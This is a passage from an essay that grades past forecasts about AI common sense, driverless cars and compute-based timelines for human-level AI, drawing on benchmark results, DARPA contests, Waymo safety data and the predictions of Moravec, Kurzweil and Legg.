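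Davis was much less definite about the future. He thought a conceptual breakthrough might transform the field, but saw no way to estimate its likelihood. Without one, he thought it very unlikely that more computing power, more data and gradual improvements would change much. He saw little reason to believe that the limits would last for the next couple of decades, but even less to believe that they would not. His forecast is hard to grade because it gives no probability, but his claim about progress without a breakthrough can be checked.

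### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis also helped to design a test of the ability he thought was missing. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to Turing's game, and set it out more fully the next year with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Each item is a pair of sentences that are the same except for a word or two. One of Davis's examples is

*I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full.*

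Here "it" refers to the cup. Replacing "full" with "empty" makes "it" refer to the bottle. Always choosing the most recent noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, which scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Levesque and his colleagues named the test after Terry Winograd, who published the first such pair in 1972.

People get at least 92 percent right. The programs' scores below are for a standard set of 273 sentences, except those from the 2016 contest, which used 60 similar pronoun problems.

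| Year | Program | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entry in the only official contest | 58% |
| 2018 | A group of Google language models | 64% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, from OpenAI | 71% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on similar puzzles | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without such training | 88% |

The organisers of the 2016 contest offered $25,000 for a score close to a person's, and nobody qualified. By 2019, a program had come within a few percentage points of human accuracy.

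Davis, Morgenstern and three co-authors accepted the result in their 2022 paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* but denied that the winning programs had common sense. Some sentences turned out to be easier than intended. For example, a program deciding whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof needs to be repaired can choose the roof because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together. The sentences had also been online for years. OpenAI found that 45 percent of them overlapped with GPT-3's training text, although GPT-3 scored only 2.6 percent lower on the rest.

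In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested models more strictly. They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, and they did not train the models on similar puzzles first. The models they tested did little better than chance. RoBERTa also did worse than it had on the earlier puzzles when tested on WinoGrande, a much larger set of new puzzles from 2019 that excluded any solvable by word association. It scored 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent on WinoGrande in 2023.

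### Which tasks left the plateau

Programs have improved by very different amounts on the tasks Davis chose. The comparison is rough because the results in the two columns come from different tests. The pronoun and event results are F-scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR/(P + R).

| Task | Around 2011 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 40%, five broad groups | 84%, 200 species (2015) |
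| Deciding whether phrases refer to the same thing | 63% (2012) | 83% (2020) |
| Finding the word that reports an event | 57% | 75% (2020) |
| Naming the participants and their roles in the event | 39% | 57% (2020) |

The convolutional networks that had won the ImageNet contest improved the bird results. Most of the gain in language came from pretraining. Researchers first train a network to predict missing or following words in a huge amount of ordinary text, then train it further on a small set of examples for a particular task. A network can better predict the last word of a sentence about pouring milk if it has learned which container fills and which one empties. It can therefore pick up some knowledge of the world that nobody has written down as rules.

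Event extraction still seems to have plateaued, partly because people disagreed about the right answers on the test. Davis wrote that people did his example tasks with essentially perfect accuracy. But in 2008 Heng Ji and Grishman had scored two trained annotators against the final agreed labels for event extraction, and the annotators got only about 60 and 70 percent on finding and classifying the event words. A program could not be expected to do much better when careful readers disagreed. As with Moore's supposed floor for speech recognition, a forecaster who saw scores levelling off below 100 percent needed to know how people did on the same test.

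Davis later quoted his claim about plateaus and added, "Oh well." Whether his condition also failed depends on what counts as a conceptual breakthrough. Shannon had studied next-word prediction around 1950, and neural networks trained by backpropagation were also decades old. The transformer was new in 2017, but it built on earlier networks and was valuable largely because it made good use of more data and computing power. That is close to the combination Davis thought very unlikely to succeed. His defenders can reply that pretraining was the breakthrough and that he had explicitly allowed for one. Still, his condition seems to have failed too, since few people in 2012 would have called predicting words on a larger scale a new concept. Even in 2019, when pretraining was already raising scores, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* listed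 common sense among the abilities that researchers thought existing methods might never produce.

### Tests of common sense since 2020

Davis kept testing the new models. In 2020 he and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, gave GPT-3 the beginnings of 157 short stories and judged whether it continued them sensibly. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. One story resembled Davis's old question about bleach. A thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it without smelling anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The model sometimes followed the usual course of such stories, in which a strange drink is poison, regardless of what was in the glass. Davis and Marcus were looking for weaknesses, so their count doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

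After GPT-3 appeared, Davis still expected his astronomy questions to remain difficult for years or even decades. He thought language models handled "ever", "never" and yes-or-no questions very badly. His forecast was too pessimistic, since leading chatbots now usually answer the eclipse question correctly and explain why, and they can do the same with the milk and the bleach. However, his examples have become weak tests because his paper has been online for more than a decade.

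In 2023 Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote 105 new science and mathematics problems to test GPT-4, which could pass calculations to Wolfram Alpha or write its own programs. These tools helped a lot, but GPT-4 often failed to put a problem in a form that the tools could solve. In a survey the same year, Davis counted 139 sets of questions for testing common sense. He found that many contained errors and that large parts of common sense had no test.

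Newer tests therefore use fresh questions with misleading details. SimpleBench, from 2024, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday objects, time and social situations. Its makers keep most of them private. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, though that is too few people to measure human performance precisely. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in autumn 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent in November 2025. That is fast progress for an ability Davis described as barely automated.

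In February 2026 a simpler question spread online: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Several leading chatbots recommended walking, often with remarks about fuel and exercise. The person has to drive because the car needs to be there, although most advice about such short distances is to walk.

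## Driverless cars

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that one third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Senator John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had called for a similar target that March. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, reported that Warner conceded the services would be starting from scratch but wanted to push them by "laying down a marker". So the date was a target that nobody had derived from a measured trend. The law also called only for "remotely controlled" technology, which a soldier could steer from a distance.

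The Army missed even that. *Army Drones in Disarray* (2003) reported the National Research Council's warning that the Army would have no working ground drones until the end of the decade unless the programmes changed. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The robots the Army found useful had narrow jobs, such as disarming roadside bombs.

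In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that driving in traffic would resist automation. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) gave a shorter version of the argument, in which a computer can take over a task if the information is in a form it can use and the processing can be expressed as rules. Programmers can write the rules from the logic of the task or estimate them from past cases. For example, software at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae used fourteen items on an application to predict whether the borrower would default.

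Turning a truck left across traffic seemed to fail both conditions. The driver combines what he sees and hears with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel, and he can't explain how he does it, just as a parent can't explain to a child how to balance on a bicycle. The book said it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate his behaviour, a sentence Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne quote in *Future of Employment*.

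The argument's weak point was its assumption that a program would have to "replicate" what a human driver does. An automated car can measure distances with a laser and doesn't need to feel the pedal. Nobody has to put a rule into words if a program can estimate it from examples, a possibility Levy and Murnane had themselves allowed for. However, they limited their claim to what could be done "at least today".

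### The DARPA contests

Military researchers already had slow prototypes that could cross difficult ground. According to the *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), they were working on harder terrain and assuming that Moore's law would make the vehicles faster later. DARPA wanted faster vehicles immediately, and offered a prize for one that could cross the desert in under ten hours with nobody on board and no remote control.

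| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets in a mock city |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles that started | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |

In 2004 the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, veered off a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. A football-sized rock stopped another. A third repeatedly mistook bushes for obstacles and backed away from them. Four never left the starting area. Nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 starters went farther than the best vehicle of 2004 had, and four finished within the time limit. A fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, spent the night in the desert and finished the next day.

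Faster computers explain little of this, since Moore's law implies a speedup of only about 1.7 times over nineteen months. Before both races, DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) say in *Stanley* that their Stanford team therefore treated the race as a software problem. Their winning car, a modified Volkswagen, ran its driving software on three computers.

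Stanley carried five lasers that measured the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. At 40 miles an hour a car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, too little time to avoid an obstacle on loose ground. A camera could see farther but could not measure distance or tell by itself which surfaces were safe. The software combined them as follows:

1. It used the laser measurements to find a patch of drivable ground just in front of the car.
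2. It looked up the same patch in the camera image and learned its colours and textures.
3. It marked similar-looking areas farther away as probably drivable.
4. It repeated this ten times a second, so it adapted as the car moved from gravel to a dry lake bed.

Stanley's software built its map from laser scans taken at slightly different moments, so a small error in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. The software therefore calculated the probability of an obstacle, given the likely size of such errors, and marked one only when that probability exceeded a threshold. The team also began testing a complete prototype in the desert in December 2004, and by the time of the race it had driven many hundreds of miles by itself.

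The task was narrower than the length of the course suggests. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file with 2,935 points along the route, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits, so the cars did not have to choose a route. They also did not have to deal with moving traffic, because officials paused a slower car whenever a faster one came up behind it.

The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic. The robots shared the streets with about three dozen human-driven cars and had to merge, park and take turns at intersections under California's traffic rules. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Stanford's Junior crossed the line nineteen minutes later, according to DARPA. Junior tracked moving objects by comparing successive laser scans. If a space was empty in one scan and occupied in the next, something had probably moved into it. Two other robots, from Cornell and MIT,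 collided at low speed.

### Google's project

Google hired several of the contestants, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and started its own project in 2009. In October 2010 it announced that its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person at the wheel who occasionally took over. In August 2012 it reported that the cars had driven more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. It also listed snow-covered roads and temporary construction signs as problems still to solve.

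Many economists thought this settled the argument about the left turn. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in extracts collected in *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, use Google's announcement to show how far progress had surprised careful researchers. Daniel Susskind of Oxford cites driving as a case where economists underestimated technology by using their usual method of sorting work into tasks that computers can and can't do. Osborne set the sentence about the driver's rules beside the licence that Nevada issued to a "fully autonomous" Google car in 2012. The licence was for testing, and the state required people in the car.

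Levy and Murnane were wrong about what was technically possible, since robot cars were handling intersections among human drivers by 2007. They were more accurate about jobs. No company offered driverless rides to the general public until 2020, so a truck driver who relied on their book in 2004 would have been no worse off for many years.

### The promises and their grades

Ray Kurzweil had expected cars to drive themselves on specially equipped highways by 2009. After Google's announcements, the heads of car and technology companies began to give dates too.

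| Date | Who | Forecast | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | General Motors | Hands-free highway driving could be ready "by mid-decade" | About two years early: on sale in 2017, and the driver must watch the road |
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People could count on one hand the years until ordinary people experienced self-driving cars | Right only on a generous reading |
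| August 2013 | Nissan | "Commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020" | Wrong: its cars still needed an attentive driver |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16 | Wrong for nearly everyone of that age |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Wrong |
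| August 2016 | Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a ride service in 2021 | Wrong: Argo AI, which was developing the system, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Wrong |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong: Tesla began with a few cars in 2025 |

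Brin's forecast is the hardest to grade because it depends on what "ordinary people" means. In April 2017, within his five years, Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, invited families in Phoenix to use its cars, with an employee still behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. Brin was right if a few hundred volunteers riding with an employee count, but his forecast was three years too early if it meant that anyone with the app could ride without a driver. Most of the world still has no such service.

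The modest forecasts in the table missed by a few years, while the forecasts of mass use were far off. The misses partly reflect selection, because people remember and repeat the boldest statements. Most of the forecasters also had investors or customers to impress. In September 2012, members of the engineering association IEEE expected autonomous vehicles to make up as much as 75 percent of the cars on the road by 2040. That forecast is still open, and it will be difficult to judge wrong because "as much as" sets only an upper limit.

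### Miles between failures

Driverless cars went from 7 miles of desert to 300,000 miles of public road in eight years, while other kinds of robots improved slowly, for example at grasping unfamiliar objects. Despite this progress, the field's forecasts were too early. The contests measured whether a car could finish a course, but a car without a driver also has to go a very long way between failures.

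Suppose a car fails at random, on average once every 200 miles. Its chance of completing the 132-mile desert course is e^(−132/200), or 52 percent. A car that fails once every few hours can therefore still have a better than even chance of finishing the race. Thrun reports nearly 6 million US traffic accidents a year in *Toward Robotic Cars*. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, or roughly 500,000 miles per accident. Most of the desert failures were harmless, but 500,000 miles is still 2,500 times the distance between the car's failures.

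A forecaster could have extended the contest results in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In 2004 the 13 starters covered a total of 29 miles before all of them failed, or one failure every 2.2 miles. In 2005 the 23 starters covered 1,112 miles with 18 failures, or one every 62 miles, a nearly thirtyfold improvement in nineteen months. At that rate, cars would have reached 500,000 miles between failures in early 2010. The calculation compares two different routes and counts a stuck wheel the same as a crash, but someone who had just watched the 2005 race could reasonably have found that date plausible.

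Google's figure of 300,000 accident-free miles is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. At the national accident rate, an average driver would have about a 55 percent chance of going that far without an accident, and Google's cars had trained people ready to take over.

Proving that a car is less likely to kill someone takes far longer. In 2013 there were about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If a car has a death rate of *r* per mile, then

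P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a car's rate is below the human one, its developer needs a record so long that a car with the human rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of matching it. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. After any major change to the software, the earlier miles may no longer count. By 2012 Google's cars had driven about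 a thousandth of the 275 million miles.

### Rare events

Reliability is slow to improve as well as to measure. Suppose ten kinds of difficult situation each occur once every 1,000 miles, and a thousand other kinds each occur once every million miles. A car that can't handle any of them fails about once every 91 miles. Engineers who fix the ten common problems raise this to 1,000 miles, an elevenfold gain. If they then fix ten of the rare ones with the same effort, the distance rises to only 1,010 miles. They may not know which problems to fix, because in 300,000 miles of testing they would encounter only about a quarter of the rare kinds.

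This resembles the pattern Ernest Davis described for language software, with easy gains at first and very hard ones later. The example exaggerates the difficulty, since a good fix often handles many related situations, and engineers can rehearse rare ones in simulation. But the people who built the cars already knew its main point. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun listed new roads, moved lanes and construction zones among the rare events that none of the contests had included. He wrote that the contest vehicles were "far too unreliable for practical use" and that components had to become "orders of magnitude more reliable", but he gave no date for this.

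The companies' reports to California show the distance between takeovers growing. Google's drivers took over 341 times in 424,000 miles between September 2014 and November 2015, or about once every 1,240 miles. Google replayed the incidents in simulation and found that 13 would have ended in contact with something if the driver had not taken over. In 2018 Waymo reported about one takeover every 11,000 miles. Each company decided which takeovers to report and where to drive, so the figures are a poor way to compare companies, but a ninefold improvement in about three years is substantial, though much slower than the pace between the two desert races.

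A single unusual accident could also undo years of work. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Because its software had misjudged the collision, it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

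### Driverless services in 2026

By February 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It then opened to riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, many of them in Wuhan, and Pony.ai ran paid services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Amazon's Zoox offered free rides in Las Vegas and parts of San Francisco in a vehicle without a steering wheel. Tesla started offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and began removing that employee from some cars in January 2026.

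Thrun had expected automation to begin on highways, which he thought were by far the easiest roads for robots, and to reach door-to-door taxis later. He was right about systems that assist a driver, but Waymo carried the public on city streets for years before it opened freeways to them in November 2025. Freeways present fewer unusual situations, but mistakes at 65 miles an hour are much more dangerous, and the car can't simply stop.

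The safety evidence is strongest for Waymo. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, although so few occurred that the margin of error is wide. The insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part in both studies, but it publishes its crash data, so others can check much of the work.

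Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, less than half the 275 million calculated above. The number needed is probably higher, because slow city streets have fewer deaths per mile than the national average. People have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

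The remaining failures are mostly rare ones. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. On 20 December, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they often sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, leaving cars stopped in the streets, and Waymo suspended its service.

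Waymo's recall over the school buses covered about 3,000 cars, while the United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles. Each service operates only within a mapped area, and heavy snow is still a barrier for most of them.

Trucks, the vehicles in Levy and Murnane's example, are further behind. In the spring of 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

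## Extrapolating from computing power

In 1979 a wheeled robot that Hans Moravec had programmed at Stanford University crossed a room full of chairs in about five hours. It stopped after each metre for ten minutes or more while a computer located the chairs from its camera pictures. Moravec had thought since the early 1970s that such computers were far too slow, and he turned this idea into a way of predicting when human-level AI would arrive. If the brain is equivalent to a computer of a certain speed, and computers get faster at a steady rate, one can calculate when an affordable machine will match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous.

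The calculation needs no record of progress in chess, speech or driving. Let *B* be the brain's speed in operations per second, *C* the speed of a computer that researchers can afford today, and *d* the time in which affordable speed doubles. The speed has to double log₂(*B*/*C*) times, so

wait = d × log₂(B/C)

In 2012 NVIDIA's GTX 680 graphics card cost about $500 and could do roughly 3 × 10¹² arithmetic operations a second. If the brain does *B* = 10¹⁴ operations a second, it is 33 times as fast as the card. Closing that gap would take 5.1 doublings in speed, or 7.6 years at 18 months per doubling. The table gives the year in which a card of the same price would match the brain.

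| Brain's speed (operations a second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2020 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2024 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2030 | 2040 | 2058 |

With an 18-month doubling, raising the estimate of *B* a hundredfold delays the date by only about ten years. This made the argument attractive, because nobody knew *B* to within a factor of 100. But the whole wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error there can shift the date more. In the bottom row, increasing the doubling time from 12 to 30 months delays the date by 28 years.

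### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. He estimated *B* in three steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second.
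2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such report, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The older method would give only 10¹² with the counts in his 1998 paper, which were 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain.

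Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with grandmaster-level results. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. If better software can reduce the computation needed for strong chess that much, Deep Blue's speed is very weak evidence of the brain's speed.

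Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* mentioned a $1,600 Apple laptop that ran more than 500 million instructions a second. He estimated that the brain had 200,000 times as much computing power, a difference of 17.6 doublings. He wrote that the computing power available at a given cost had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, a laptop at the same price would match the brain in 2034, 2025 or 2017. His forecast that a $1,000 machine would be fast enough in the 2020s was in the middle of that range. He expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, so he allowed a couple of decades for everything besides the hardware.

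Moravec's earliest forecasts had been much bolder. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a fast enough machine in about ten years by wiring together a million chips. By the end of the decade his estimate was about twenty years, and by the mid-1980s it was 2020 or 2030. The date hardly changed after that, even though he raised the target from 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 in the 1980s to 10¹⁴ for $1,000 later, a hundred times as much computing per dollar. Computing prices had fallen faster than he expected, which roughly offset the higher target.

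### Kurzweil's date of 2029

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated *B* differently. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed around 2020 and allowed about another decade for the software, much of which he thought researchers would write by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. He therefore expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029. In *So what is the singularity*, Kurzweil (2005) again expected machines to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century".

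Kurzweil based his case for continued growth on more than Moore's law. He argued that a single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. As it levels off, engineers and investors look harder for a replacement, which starts a new curve. Chips were the fifth technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Engineers also use each generation of computers to design the next, so he expected the doubling time to shrink. He called this the law of accelerating returns.

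His numbers depend heavily on the shrinking doubling time. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that the power of information technology was doubling every year and would grow by a factor of a billion in 25 years. Twenty-five yearly doublings give a factor of only about 34 million. A factor of a billion takes 30 doublings, so the doubling time would have to average ten months. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress. That number follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

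Kurzweil was confident because a successor technology had always turned up before. Moravec similarly answered predictions that Moore's law would end by noting that engineers had published such predictions in the mid-1970s and again in 1996. But extrapolating from past successes can't reveal a problem in the underlying technology, and chip engineers in the early 2000s knew of one. For decades, transistors had used proportionally less power as they shrank, and this was coming to an end. Around 2005, individual processor cores stopped getting much faster, and manufacturers added more cores instead.

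In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Their rules are much stricter than Turing's, which gave the questioner five minutes. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must on the whole rate it at least as human as two of the three people.

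### Legg's distribution

Kurzweil gave hardly any indication of how sure he was of his forecasts, but Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, published a probability distribution. Since 1999, Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AI for 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90 percent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

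Legg thought hardware was nearly a solved problem. A PC with two high-end graphics cards already did about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ by 2020. For the remaining problem, the algorithms, he relied on neuroscience, particularly evidence that the brain learns from reward in much the same way as some existing programs do. He considered the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, a much harder problem, and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon. But he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have layered networks that could model sequences of events well enough to do the cortex's job.

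Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected to the narrow range. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 percent sure of an 18-year window. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, who strongly disagreed with Legg. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and the design of general AI, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's argument was stronger, because agreement among a few people who share an unusual interest is weak evidence for such a narrow window.

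Legg's answers also varied. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, fourteen years beyond the end of his earlier range. Yet at the end of that year he said his forecast was unchanged, and described it as log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of later dates. If the curve starts in 2010, its median is 2027. It then gives almost exactly even odds of human-level AI by the end of 2026, so a failure to reach it by then would barely count against his forecast.

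His intermediate forecasts are easier to grade. Frontier became the first supercomputer to do 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test in May 2022, about two years later than he forecast. His guess about networks that model sequences was good. Large language models are such networks and were improving quickly by 2019, though they use a design that did not exist when he wrote. In 2011 he also expected that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a single system that learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

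Legg has kept his forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2028, JD Supra, a legal news site, reported in 2023. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same odds from a later interview, where "minimal AGI" means a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years after that. "Roughly human level" in 2009 could have meant either system, so the newer definitions make it easier to judge whether he was right.

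### Whether software follows hardware

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala argued in 2012 that forecasters can predict the arrival of human-level AI from the date when hardware becomes fast enough only if no new insight is needed. John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser, had held a stronger version of this view decades earlier. He thought computers were already fast enough and that the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs.

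Moravec believed the ideas would come as researchers got better machines. In his 1998 paper, he listed what vision programs could do at different computer speeds. A million instructions a second was enough to follow a white line, and a hundred million was enough to follow a road. He saw the same pattern in programs that read printed text. At ten million instructions a second, programmers designed the detectors for parts of letters by hand, but at a hundred million, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Legg similarly argued that faster machines let researchers test more algorithms and get useful results from inefficient ones.

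In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson reasoned that if this were true, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up the field. Companies have since tried something like the first half of that, and the results support Moravec's view over McCarthy's. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, for example, used an old method that graphics chips had made practical. But the transformer was a new design, and by most estimates better algorithms account for a large part of the progress since 2012. Armstrong and Sotala's objection therefore still applies to predicting the date. A forecaster in 2012 could have expected new ideas to come with cheaper computing, but had no way to tell how many the goal required.

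### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article against Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They mainly disputed his date of 2045 for what he called the singularity, when machine intelligence would change human life beyond recognition. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or writing something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

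Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find that it has more parts and more special cases than they thought, so each further step takes longer. Discoveries about the brain also come irregularly. A scan alone would not be enough to duplicate a brain. The article's best-known comparison was with birds. An engineer cannot learn how a bird flies from a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the engineer also needs to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes the article as cautionary.

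Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they suggested, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that removing the repetition would leave about 50 million, roughly half of which concern the brain. He compared the design to a program of about a million lines. He argued that the trillions of connections in an adult brain come from repeating a few patterns and then learning, so researchers only have to work out the patterns.

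Biologists had already criticised the genome argument in 2010. The genome guides a long process in which cells, proteins and the outside world interact, so it resembles a recipe more than a blueprint. Someone who had the text but didn't know how cells interpret it could not build a brain from it. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain's design from the genome, and had used its size only to set an upper limit on the design's complexity. That seems fair, but a short description can be extremely hard to decipher, and his forecast depended on deciphering it by the 2020s.

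AI Impacts said that the dispute depended on how fast brain science and AI were progressing, and that Allen gave too little evidence to settle it. There is more evidence now. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a human brain could be built in a computer within ten years. The large European project that grew out of his work ended in 2023 without building one. In October 2024 researchers published a full map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and the map does not explain everything that even the fly's brain does.

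Allen and Greaves were therefore right about the route Kurzweil was counting on. But they had also dismissed the third route, building from scratch, which produced the progress. Researchers developed language models with little help from brain scans. If Kurzweil wins his bet in 2029, he will have predicted the date correctly despite being largely wrong about how researchers would get there.

### Grading Kurzweil's record

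Kurzweil often pointed to his past accuracy as a reason to trust his later dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many forecasts for 2009. He first graded 108 of them and found 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 and found 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

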